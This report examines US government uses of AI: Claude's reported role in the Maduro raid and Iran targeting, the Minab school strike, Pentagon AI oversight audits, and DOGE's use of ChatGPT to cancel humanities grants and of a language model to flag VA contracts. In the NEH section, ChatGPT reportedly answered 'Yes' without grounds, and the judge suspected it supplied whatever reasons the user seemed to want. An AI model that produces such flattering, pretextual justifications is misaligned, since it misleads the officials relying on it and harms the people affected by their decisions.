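The Pentagon got AI models for all lawful uses despite Anthropic's refusal. xAI had already agreed, OpenAI signed within hours, and Google signed two months later. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* argues that the best models are close substitutes, with users preferring the top one to lower-ranked ones only about six times in ten. A customer that can easily switch loses little when one supplier refuses. Defense officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude on classified networks was difficult, so the refusal probably caused some delay. But the military kept using Claude during the litigation.

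The refusal had a larger effect on public debate. It made purchased data and autonomous weapons the main questions about every later deal, and OpenAI probably would not have got its March 2 amendment without that attention. The clearest improvement in contract terms may therefore have gone to one of Anthropic's competitors.

A developer that keeps working with the government could in principle prevent more misuse than one that leaves, because it can stop particular misuses if it sees prompts and runs its own classifiers. It can also withdraw a service after learning of abuse, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit in 2025. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, an OpenAI model with working safeguards is better than the likely alternative.

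There is no public example of OpenAI's classifiers blocking a Pentagon request or of its engineers stopping a particular use. Such interventions on a classified network might well stay secret, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the safeguards do nothing. If the government allowed it, OpenAI could publish how many requests its safeguards block and whether the Pentagon has asked it to change them.

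The September ruling against Anthropic may also make it harder for OpenAI to use its safeguards. The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 act as requiring no bad motive, so the act could also cover OpenAI, which reserves the right to update classifiers that might block lawful military requests. In a serious disagreement, OpenAI might have to switch off a safeguard or risk the same designation as Anthropic.

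## AI models in the military operations in Venezuela and Iran

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over contract terms, US forces were reportedly using Claude in combat. Anonymous sources have linked it to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and to targeting in the war with Iran. That war began on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has published an account of what the model did. The lack of an account matters most for a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed more than a hundred children on the first day of the war. The evidence points mainly to outdated intelligence as the cause, but it does not rule out that AI contributed.

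### Claude and the capture of Maduro

The Wall Street Journal reported on February 13 that the military had used Claude in the raid, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the story but could not verify it. The Journal's sources said the Pentagon had access to Claude through Palantir Technologies, a data company that supplies the military and federal law enforcement. According to WFMD, Anthropic would not discuss whether the military had used its model in any particular operation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

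The claim is plausible because the Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, but the reporting does not establish what Claude did. It might have summarized intelligence reports in the weeks before the raid, which is office work, or it might have helped to track Maduro's movements. Using it for tracking would raise much harder questions about reliability.

Fox News noted that Anthropic's public guidelines prohibit using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance. The company's policy for Pentagon work was looser, and a raid by soldiers to seize a foreign leader would not obviously have broken it. Fox also quoted an anonymous source who said that Anthropic could see how its customers used Claude on classified networks and was confident they had followed the rules. The court record contradicts the claim that Anthropic could see this use, since the government did not dispute that the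 company cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic may have had assurances from Palantir, but it could not have checked them itself.

### An executive's question to a contractor

After the raid, an Anthropic employee allegedly asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude, according to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026). *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Axios and describes Anthropic as raising concerns, which implies that the company objected as well as asked.

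The Pentagon took Anthropic's question as an objection. In his March 2 memorandum, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although the company's contract clearly permitted that use. He listed this among the reasons Anthropic had become a greater risk. He later said he was referring to a comment by an Anthropic executive to a vendor of operational support software. A senior administration official had already complained to reporters that the question suggested Anthropic might disapprove of the raid.

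Amodei told the Pentagon before it excluded Anthropic that the company had no objection, and the government does not dispute that he said this. He also said publicly on February 26 that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations."

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude. The court's statement of facts does not name the operation, but press reports link it to the Maduro raid. That link is probably right, although Michael referred to active operations and Anthropic reportedly asked its question after the raid.

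The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in reliable suppliers that do not discuss secret operations with people who have no need to know about them. But Anthropic could not see the prompts, so asking the contractor was almost its only way to check whether the Pentagon was following the usage policy. The Pentagon then used the question to justify excluding the company, and its lawyers relied on it in court. Another developer with limits on use in its contract might now prefer not to ask. A contract could reduce this problem by naming an official with the right clearances whom the developer may ask.

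### From intelligence data to an approved target

The main targeting software in both reported uses is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as a system that automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The current version, the Maven Smart System, also combines these detections with other intelligence. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

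Finding a truck in a drone video is a job for image recognition. A language model such as Claude works mostly with text, so it would be more useful later in the process, as the table shows.

| Step | What happens | Reported part of a language model | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones, radar and informants supply data | None | No specific claim |
| Detection | Maven finds objects in images and video | None; image recognition does this | GAO |
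| Analysis | Software and analysts combine detections with written intelligence | Claude helps identify points of interest | Press report |
| Ranking | Software orders possible targets and suggests weapons | Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications | Press report; disputed in part |
| Review | Analysts and lawyers check the evidence, protected sites and likely civilian harm | Not publicly known | None |
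| Approval | A commander decides whether to strike | None; a person decides | Statement by Amodei about Iran |

Press accounts differ on how much Claude did in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively, but not to draw up target lists. Air Force Times described a larger role, in which Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

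The first three accounts could all be true, because a model can rank or describe possible targets that analysts or other software have already identified. The Decoder's figure is less convincing because the Washington Post had reported that Maven produced hundreds of coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's results to one component.

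A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Commanders could have spent longer on each, since many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war. The pace still makes the quality of review important. A commander who receives a ranked list with a fluent legal justification beside each target may approve it without looking closely at the evidence, especially if earlier recommendations were good.

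Amodei said that any use of Claude in the Minab strike would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude," as quoted by Amnesty International USA. He is right about the company's exception, but neither that exception nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifies how much time or information the person making the final call must have.

### The strike on the school in Minab

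According to Just Security, the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was on the same block as buildings used by Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, and those buildings were lawful targets. At least one US missile hit the school on February 28. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and some news reports gave totals of about 180.

By March 11, the New York Times was reporting that military investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible, and that the strike was based on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) said this showed that the military had failed to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. Sources briefed on the inquiry told CNN that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. One person told the Washington Post that the building had been an approved target identified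 as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A second mentioned a nearby arms depot but did not know whether officials had confused the two.

The military may have had a warning years before the strike. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. These accounts all depend on anonymous sources describing an unfinished inquiry, though several news organizations reached much the same explanation.

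It is less clear whether AI contributed. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites people who blamed human error. Former military leaders told Semafor that the Revolutionary Guard complex would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance. They said AI currently helps more with unknown or moving targets, such as Maduro. The Asser Institute, a Dutch center for international law, noted that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered software.

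In September, Bloomberg attributed the strike partly to "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology," in a passage that House Judiciary Democrats (2026) quoted. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. That would fit Semafor's account. If the target database still listed the school as a military building, Maven could have recommended it because of an old human error, and reviewers could have trusted the recommendation too much. Nobody has published evidence that Claude in particular made a mistake about the school.

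In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that US forces had intentionally targeted the school building, and it rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the neighboring military site had gone astray, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and US forces could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. But failing to check a target properly can itself break the law, so blaming old data or a computer's recommendation would not necessarily clear the people who approved the strike.

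A CNN report from the same period, cited in the House Democrats' letter, describes a clearer failure by a chatbot. According to CNN, the military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources were anonymous, and the letter does not identify the chatbot. If the account is accurate, the danger came from someone taking the routine step of passing on a model's answer as intelligence without checking it.

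### What the Pentagon has withheld

The head of Central Command told lawmakers on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026), reported that the military had evidence almost immediately, but that in early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. CNN then reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigation was still unpublished on October 23.

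The Pentagon has good reasons to keep parts of it secret, because the file could reveal how it collects intelligence and how quickly it can strike. But it could publish the cause, the role of any AI system and the disciplinary outcome without revealing these things. To establish AI's role, investigators would need several kinds of records:

- the database entry for the building, with the dates of the images and reports behind it and the names of those who edited it
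- Maven's record of when the site appeared on a target list, where it ranked and which data affected the ranking
- any prompts about the site, the documents a language model received with them, its answers and the version of the model
- the check against the list of protected sites, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal review
- the times at which each person opened and approved the file

Investigators would need more than the risk scores that Claude Gov records, because a prompt's score does not show what the model answered or whether anyone relied on the answer. But a deployed Claude model does not change, so investigators with the original prompts could rerun them on the same version. They would need to do this many times, since a model's answers vary. They could then learn whether the model usually missed signs of a school or had raised a warning that someone ignored.

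No public document shows that the Pentagon kept all of these records. The National Archives tells agencies to keep the AI inputs and results they rely on for decisions, but lets each agency judge when a use is important enough to require this (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Using AI to choose bombing targets would seem to easily meet that threshold.

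AI might also help prevent such mistakes. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This report is not well corroborated, but the idea is sensible. A program that compared every old target with recent satellite images and public maps might have flagged the school. The military would still need someone with the authority to remove a doubtful target from the list.

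### The offices for reducing civilian harm

The Pentagon had been building a staff for roughly that purpose. Congress included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in the defense act for 2023, and the Biden administration placed specialists in military commands to help planners understand where civilians were and to learn from past strikes.

Hegseth dramatically scaled back the center soon after taking office in 2025, according to Michigan Public. ProPublica reported that he dissolved the wider civilian protection mission as he prioritized "lethality", and that one of its officials, Wes Bryant, lost his job in the cuts. Hegseth can shrink an office that Congress created much more easily than he can abolish it, because a statute may require the office to exist without guaranteeing it enough staff.

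He has criticized "stupid rules of engagement" that he says get in the way of winning. A fair argument for his view is that military lawyers and commanders must protect civilians anyway, and that another layer of review can delay a strike until the target has moved. That argument is weaker for a building that had been on a list for years. Planners had time to look at new images, and checking the surroundings of fixed targets was among the specialists' main tasks.

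More than 45 senators pressed Hegseth about the strike in March and argued that the cuts had deprived commands of crucial resources, according to the Daily Herald. The cuts left fewer people whose main job was to ask whether a target was still military, and fewer who could investigate independently of the officers who had approved the strike. Nobody can show that a larger staff would have saved the school, especially if the analyst's note was in a system the staff could not search.

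### GAO's study of responsible AI in the Pentagon

GAO's report of October 14, 2026 is the most thorough public audit of how the Pentagon oversees AI, though GAO did not investigate either operation. In 2021, the deputy secretary set six broad principles for "responsible AI," the Pentagon's term for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the military services, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI system or use each. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the raid in Venezuela and the war in Iran, although GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026. GAO cautioned that the ten selected cases cannot represent the whole department. The survey also relied on what offices said about their safeguards, which is weaker evidence than testing the systems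 or reading their logs.

Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps toward carrying out oversight. Respondents for four systems said that none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Without such monitoring, an office might learn about an error only after someone had acted on it.

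According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The Pentagon therefore has trouble inspecting some of the models it uses, even though it insists on controlling their use.

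Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026 and that the true number was probably higher. Most civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but GAO notes that the Pentagon is exempt. The total is also a poor measure of risk, since a program for sorting invoices and one for recognizing targets could each count as one case.

The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its officials were busy with other projects. Four components told GAO that collaboration could have helped solve problems they ran into during that period. The council has since resumed meeting but has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it must meet.

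The office behind the program is also short of staff. It had filled three of ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. Under the reorganization, the Pentagon's AI office stopped reporting to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael held when he negotiated with Anthropic. Making one official responsible for both adopting and overseeing AI could speed up decisions, but it also gives that official a reason to treat safeguards as delays.

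GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email but gave no completion date, and GAO lists them as open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier advice, including a recommendation to define and identify its AI workforce. Neither of the new recommendations would give the office the right to inspect target files or suspend a system, and without such powers even a fully staffed office would have limited influence.

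### The president's conversations with Grok

In October 2026, Time reported that President Trump had "spent hours" talking with xAI's Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro a few weeks later.

Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about this on October 28. They said official prompts by the president and his staff, and the chatbots' answers, were government property that he must preserve under the Presidential Records Act. They requested a closed briefing by November 11 on record keeping, supplier contracts, cybersecurity, who could access the conversations, and any past incidents.

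Their concern about security is reasonable, because a question about a secret operation could reveal it to anyone with access to the chatbot's records. Asking about public opinion in Venezuela is weaker evidence that Grok influenced the decision to attack. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The letter also mentioned the school strike and the Chinese ship, but neither case establishes that Grok played a role.

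There is no public sign that the briefing took place. The only known answer came from a White House official, who told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law. That doesn't establish which records it keeps. According to House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in April that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, and an official who agrees could believe that the law requires very little.

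On May 20, a federal judge in Washington limited the effect of the opinion by ordering White House offices, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply fully with the act, DRG News (2026) reported. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit scheduled arguments for October 16, according to the cover of a supporting brief by Members of Congress (2026). If the order covers the conversation with Grok, destroying a record of it could be contempt of court. But preserving the record would not by itself let Congress or the public read it soon, because the act generally keeps presidential records closed for at least five years after a president leaves office.

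### What Congress can compel

Raskin and Garcia could not force Trump to reply because their party was in the minority. In the House, committee chairs usually issue subpoenas, either on their own authority or after a committee vote, and the majority can block any subpoena the minority seeks. The minority can write letters, question witnesses at hearings the majority calls, and ask GAO for an audit. A member can also introduce a resolution requesting documents from the president or an agency, but the majority can vote it down.

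A 1928 law gives the minority somewhat more leverage. Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee may request information from an executive agency, which "shall" provide it. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that members could sue when an agency refused, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. It is therefore unclear whether a court would enforce such a request. The law would be more useful for seeking records from the Pentagon than from the White House, which probably does not count as an agency.

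The Democrats' victory in the November midterms gives them a better chance of getting answers. Raw Story's *Trump faces demand for answers over his secret 'deeply disturbing' habit* (2026) had reported that Raskin and Garcia were expected to chair the two committees. They would gain subpoena power when the new House organizes in January 2027, and could then call Pentagon officials to testify under oath about Minab.

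Enforcing a subpoena against the administration would still be slow. The House can refer an official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, and the president can claim executive privilege over advice he received. The House can also sue, but that takes time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

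The companies may be easier to get information from. If Trump used the ordinary version of Grok, xAI may have its own record of the conversation, and a committee could subpoena it. Palantir could explain how Claude fits into Maven, although much of the answer would be classified. The president's November order telling contractors to withhold communications he considers privileged could lead to a dispute with either company. Anthropic could describe what it sold and what it asked Palantir, but it has no prompts from the classified network to hand over.

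Congress can also apply pressure by withholding money, which does not require a prosecutor. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the Minab investigation, two inquiries into civilian harm in Yemen, and unedited videos of strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The limit would have legal effect only if the final act included it. Republicans led the committee, so at least some members of the president's party were willing to demand the findings.

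## DOGE's use of chatbots to cut grants and contracts

The fullest public record of US officials acting on a chatbot's answers comes from a lawsuit over humanities grants. In April 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, ended more than 1,400 grants. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the projects related to diversity. A court later obtained the question, the answers and many of the related emails. DOGE also used an AI tool to pick out contracts for cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), but it is still unclear who made the final decisions.

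### DOGE's legal status and its access to data

DOGE was a set of offices and teams rather than a department, despite its name. Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025 renamed a White House technology office the U.S. DOGE Service, created a temporary organization within it, and required agencies to set up their own DOGE teams. The temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, but GAO's *DOGE* (2026) notes that the wider service and the agency teams could continue. GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) identified 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026.

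The order also required agency heads to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. DOGE staff testified that pushing for high-level access was "operating procedure," according to Government Executive. At the Treasury, a senior official lost his job after refusing such access, and the DOGE team got broad access to information in three federal payment systems. GAO examined 14 security controls at the bureau running those systems and found that the bureau had implemented only five.

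The government described DOGE's legal status differently from case to case. It told the Supreme Court that DOGE was "purely advisory" and therefore exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. In another case, it argued that DOGE was an agency under a law that lets agencies lend each other staff. The judge in that case remarked that DOGE seemed to be an agency only when this was convenient. The claim that DOGE was only an adviser later hurt the government, because an adviser has no power to end a grant.

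### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, archives, museums and public education. Expert panels, staff and a council of private citizens normally review an application before the chair decides. The NEH had very rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, where the recipient had broken the grant's terms. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the ruling that decided the case, includes his testimony and is the main source on what DOGE did.

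In early 2025, NEH staff rated Biden-era grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice, and what the administration calls gender ideology. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding all three. On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had never administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay," "tribal," "melting pot" and "equality," and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

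Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to end among those that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to the president's orders. Nobody had told him to use a chatbot, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*. For each grant, he asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that he also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description."

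Fox gave ChatGPT only a short description of each project from a spreadsheet. He did not include the application or the experts' reviews, which he and Cavanaugh had not read. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued, says Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions. ChatGPT labeled 1,057 of them, about nine in ten, as DEI, according to *Court Filings Show DOGE Used ChatGPT to Purge NEH Grants*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. That share is unsurprising because the words "at all" in the question set a very low bar, and much of the humanities concerns the culture or history of some group of people.

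Some answers did not meet even that low standard. For a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, ChatGPT answered "Yes" and then only summarized the project. McMahon suspected it was supplying whatever reasons the user seemed to want. That may explain the plastics answer, but the undefined term and the low standard probably explain most of the results.

### How one answer became a decision

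The documentary *My Underground Mother* is about Jewish women whom the Nazis forced into slave labor. It draws on survivors' testimony, personal archives and a daughter's effort to reconstruct her mother's past. When Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of the project, ChatGPT answered that the film "addresses gender-based violence and overlooked histories" and amplifies marginalized voices.

Fox put ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale," combined them with the NEH staff's ratings, and prepared a list of grants to cancel. The list went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. McDonald later testified that he had never proposed ending the grant for this film.

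DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One standard version cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or anything about the recipient's project, so a filmmaker who received it could not have known which sentence had put the film on the list.

ChatGPT described the film fairly accurately, but DOGE was wrong to treat that description as a reason to withdraw the money. Congress had told the NEH to support work on the country's diversity, including the culture of minority communities, so a correct "Yes" could identify the kind of project Congress wanted supported. McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, the Miami Herald reported.

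McDonald tried to save some grants. On April 1, he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for canceling a project when the rationale itself showed no DEI component. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. DOGE therefore canceled a larger share of grants than ChatGPT had reportedly flagged. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate," and Wolfson said DOGE wanted to end any grant that did not fit the new priorities. DOGE may have used ChatGPT more to supply written reasons for ending nearly all the grants than to choose among them.

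### What the court decided

Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual recipients sued in May 2025. McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, soon temporarily blocked the terminations on free speech grounds. She then had no evidence about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's part in the decisions. She did not think the plaintiffs had shown that DOGE probably exceeded its powers.

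The government then gave her 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None explained who had chosen which grants to cut, or how. In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence of ChatGPT's role, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

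On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. She held that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants, because Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chair. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by withdrawing money from private scholars and writers because of the views it saw in their work, and that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The plaintiffs had argued that DOGE used criteria tied to race and gender to choose which grants to end.

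The government argued that McDonald was the final decision maker and that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. These positions are hard to reconcile, since McDonald did not know DOGE had used ChatGPT. McMahon rejected both, writing that the government "cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT."

Her ruling does not make it unlawful for an agency to use a chatbot. The terminations would have violated the First Amendment even if Fox had read every application himself and chosen the same grants for the same reason. If McDonald had really made the decisions, the claim about DOGE's powers would probably have failed, but the free speech claim would have survived. ChatGPT's answers mattered mainly as evidence, because they recorded a reason beside each grant.

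The court decided the case under the Constitution and the NEH's own statute, not the federal rules for high-impact AI. OpenAI's safeguards would not have helped much either, because a request to classify a paragraph looks harmless and a developer cannot tell from it that the answer will cost someone a year's income.

The ruling is more open to challenge on jurisdiction. The government argued that the dispute was really about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reverse a decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued emergency orders that favored this argument in some other grant cases. McMahon held that those cases were different because these plaintiffs relied on constitutional rights and did not ask for payment, but a higher court might disagree.

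### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025, Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, a DOGE engineer with no experience in government or health care, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that used a language model to read contracts. The program labeled a contract "munchable" if VA could supposedly do without it.

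ProPublica obtained the code and its instructions, and Lavingia published a full version. Under the instructions, the model was supposed to spare contracts "directly supporting patient care," which could include computer systems for medical records. But applying this test required knowledge of hospitals that both Lavingia and the model lacked. For example, the program flagged a contract for internet service, which a hospital needs even though it doesn't directly treat patients.

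The program also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, according to the ProPublica investigation that Truthout republished. ProPublica attributed the errors partly to outdated and inexpensive models. A better model would probably have read the prices correctly, but its judgments about which services a hospital can do without would still have been guesses.

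The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts in all, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, which reported about 600 cancellations at the time. Democratic staff of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later counted 655. One of the flagged contracts that officials canceled was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, though they may have had reasons other than the flag.

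The VA secretary said in February 2025 that DOGE's representatives were reviewing contracts to make operations efficient and direct resources toward services for veterans. Lavingia acknowledged that "mistakes were made," but told ProPublica that he had only passed lists to VA employees and that nobody ended a contract "without human review." His account has some support, because if the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts and VA canceled about 650, someone presumably rejected many of its suggestions or had not yet acted on them.

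However, VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Human review is a useful safeguard only if someone can find out who did it and what they read. According to ProPublica, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote that the list of canceled contracts VA sent them in May 2025 was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies."

### The case for faster reviews

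A new president is entitled to ask whether old spending still makes sense, and the employees who approved it have little reason to volunteer cuts. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved quickly to stop them from "dragging their feet." A language model can sort thousands of contracts much faster than people, and a wrong label does little harm if an official reads the file before acting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a defense of the administration's record as making government more efficient "to better serve the American taxpayer."

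This is a good argument for using AI to decide which files a person should read first, but not for skipping the reading, as DOGE did at the NEH. The argument also depends on the cuts saving money. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the $110 billion in savings DOGE had claimed by July 2026 were incorrect or lacked evidence. MeriTalk (2026) reported that DOGE had not supplied enough information to verify 96 percent of the savings. Unverified savings may still be real. Even so, the humanities grants, at somewhat over $100 million, would make up about a thousandth of the claimed total.

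Ending a grant halfway may also save less than the grant's full value. One canceled grant was for $349,000 to replace the heating and air conditioning at a North Carolina museum. The museum said it recovered about 70 percent of that money after the cancellation, according to Particle.news.

The administration's supporters can also argue that officials acting for an elected president, not the chatbot, made these decisions. The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants* reports that McDonald said the president had instructed the agency to cooperate with DOGE. The Advocate reported that Fox testified the president's order on DEI was "the lens" for the review.

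The court largely agreed that people were responsible, but that made their conduct harder to defend. The link to the president was also weaker than McDonald had reason to believe. On March 31, Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top." Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

### Why the grants case produced a record

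Everyone who lost a grant learned of it by letter, and many belonged to associations that could pay lawyers and sue on their behalf. By contrast, a veteran whose hospital lost a contract might notice a longer wait but would not know why. The contractor would know, but federal contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience. A contractor can therefore normally claim its costs but not make the agency defend its reasons.

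Fox also kept his question and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet because he needed the answers for his lists. If he had asked about each grant in a chat window and deleted the conversation, the plaintiffs might have learned very little. DOGE and NEH staff discussed some of the work on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The American Council of Learned Societies says this violated the Federal Records Act.

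At VA, the instructions survived too, mostly because of a leak and Lavingia's willingness to publish them. They show what the program was supposed to do, but evidence of what officials did with its suggestions is missing. A judge could have ordered VA to produce emails and name the people who made the decisions, as McMahon did in New York. No court is known to have done this, so the job of getting that evidence fell mainly to Congress and its auditors.

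### GAO's audit of DOGE's access to data

From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined which computer systems DOGE teams at six agencies could use and whether the teams followed security rules. The audit did not examine DOGE's chatbots, but someone who can copy personal records from a government system could also put them into a chatbot.

| Agency | What it told GAO about access | What it told GAO about security |
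|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Various levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training; no evidence for the rest |
| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access, but not at what level | Five of six signed the rules for using its systems |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial information | Two team members took basic training; incomplete evidence on background checks |
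| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | No response |
| Small Business Administration | No response | No response |
| VA | No response | No response |

GAO learned that the teams at the first four agencies had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information. It could not determine whether team members could view or change that information. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the consumer bureau, the Department of Education and the securities regulator cited lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it from GAO. The consumer bureau also said the request was an undue burden. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information and kept it confidential.

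These refusals were part of a wider pattern. In May 2026, GAO's leaders told staff that they had faced "significant access issues" since Trump's return, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). In its August study of DOGE's personnel, GAO reported that ten agencies had provided the information it requested late or not at all.

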